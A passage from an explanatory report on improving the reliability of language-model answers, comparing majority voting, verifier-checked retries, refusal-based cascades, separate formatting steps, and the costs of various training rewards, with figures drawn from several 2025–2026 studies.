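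*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine voters on a yes-or-no question who are occasionally all misled by the same thing. Suppose that each voter is normally right 80% of the time, but on one question in ten, something misleads them all, making each wrong 80% of the time. A single voter is then right on 74% of questions and the majority on 88%. But on the misleading questions, voting lowers accuracy from 20% to 2%. One in ten unanimous verdicts would also be wrong, because unanimity doesn't make a misleading question any less likely.

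Using different models doesn't necessarily remove shared mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Part of that gap is because the vote included weaker models. Even so, at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, and the vote failed to select it on about one question in seven.

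*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports a more extreme case. In checking altered mathematical solutions, GPT-OSS 20B's score fell from 76.30% with single attempts to 32.04% with voting. Voting alone can't explain a drop that large if the score is plain accuracy. A majority can be wrong only when at least half the votes are wrong, so voting can at most double the average error rate, here from 23.7% to 47.4%. The single attempts and the votes probably differed in some other way, such as the sampling temperature. The paper's general point still holds, because more samples can make a wrong judgment more stable.

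The benefit of voting also shrinks as models become more consistent. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that gains on newer models level off early and sometimes reverse, while compute rises in proportion to the number of samples. It recommends saving voting for difficult problems. Damani and colleagues got better accuracy than a plain vote by weighting RLCR's answers by their stated confidence.

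### Checking answers and asking again

A reliable check raises accuracy more than a vote does, because only one attempt has to be right. Suppose each attempt is right 70% of the time, and a checker accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in ten. The first answer it accepts is right with probability 0.7/(0.7 + 0.03), or 96%, after an average of 1.4 attempts. Varied reasoning helps because a second method may succeed where the first failed. Even the crude check in the Prolog study, which tested only whether a program returned a number, raised accuracy from 64.27% to 83.73% for the model with numbered steps and a structure reward.

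Where no checker exists, a model's refusals can show when another attempt is worthwhile. Mohamadi and colleagues tested two methods based on this idea on the MATH problems. The first is a cascade that queries the most cautious model first and moves to a less cautious one each time a model declines to answer. The second queries a single model, trained with a penalty of 1, repeatedly until it answers.

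| Method | Right | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade of five models | 89.97% | 1.58 |
| One model, asked up to 16 times | 90.30% | 1.43 |
| Majority of 16 | 91.05% | 16 |

Asking one model again worked slightly better than the cascade, used less compute, and avoids training five models. Both methods performed nearly as well as the vote with about a tenth of the queries. But asking repeatedly loses some of the safety gained from the penalty. On the logic puzzles, allowing up to 64 attempts raised right answers from 77.5% to 92.5%, but also raised wrong or badly formatted ones from about 3% to 7%. If mistakes would have serious consequences, a person should probably take over after the first refusal.

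The model can also format its answer in a separate step, after it has finished reasoning. In the recipe example, it could work out 750 grams by any method, and a second, short request could turn the result into one sentence for the card. A program can then check that the reply is one sentence and contains "750". The evidence for this approach is indirect. The most accurate model in the Prolog study reasoned freely and kept the formal part to a minimum. When Fu and colleagues repeated an instruction at the end of the trace, obedience improved but accuracy dropped. A separate formatting request should avoid that loss if it can't change the answer. It can't enforce an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as a ban on calculus.

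### What each method costs

Rewards add computation mostly during training, while votes and checks add it for every question. The figures below come from different models and tests, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Method | Main cost | What becomes more dependable |
|---|---|---|
| Length reward | 0 to 1 point of accuracy | Length and price of a reply |
| Language reward | Slightly worse programming | Language of the trace |
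| Instruction reward | 2.7 points on AIME 2025 | Obedience to stated constraints |
| Calibration reward | 0.9 points; 1.2 to 2.7 times the tokens | Stated confidence |
| Penalty for mistakes | 1 to 26 points fewer right answers | The answers a model does give |
| Transfer reward | 7% more computation per training step; up to 5 points | Agreement between runs |
| Structure reward | 0.8 to 21 points | Ability to audit a solution |
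| Majority of 16 | 16 times the tokens | Reruns, if errors are scattered |
| Checking each attempt | A checker and some retries | Correctness |
| Separate formatting | One short extra request | Form of the final answer |

When a task has a good automatic checker, using it is the obvious first choice, because it leaves the reasoning free and doesn't require retraining. For factual questions, where checking is difficult, a small penalty for mistakes seems to offer the most benefit for the effort. Voting is worth trying when a model's errors vary from run to run, which a developer can test by running just a few dozen questions several times each.

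None of these methods directly makes a model treat equivalent prompts alike. If a model nearly always offers a discount in response to "end my plan", a vote over 64 reruns will select the discount too. Training on varied prompts, such as the persona-mixed training described earlier, addresses that problem, and safety training addresses hostile prompts. Entropy controls preserve varied reasoning, but a developer who uses them would still need one of the methods above to make the output dependable.
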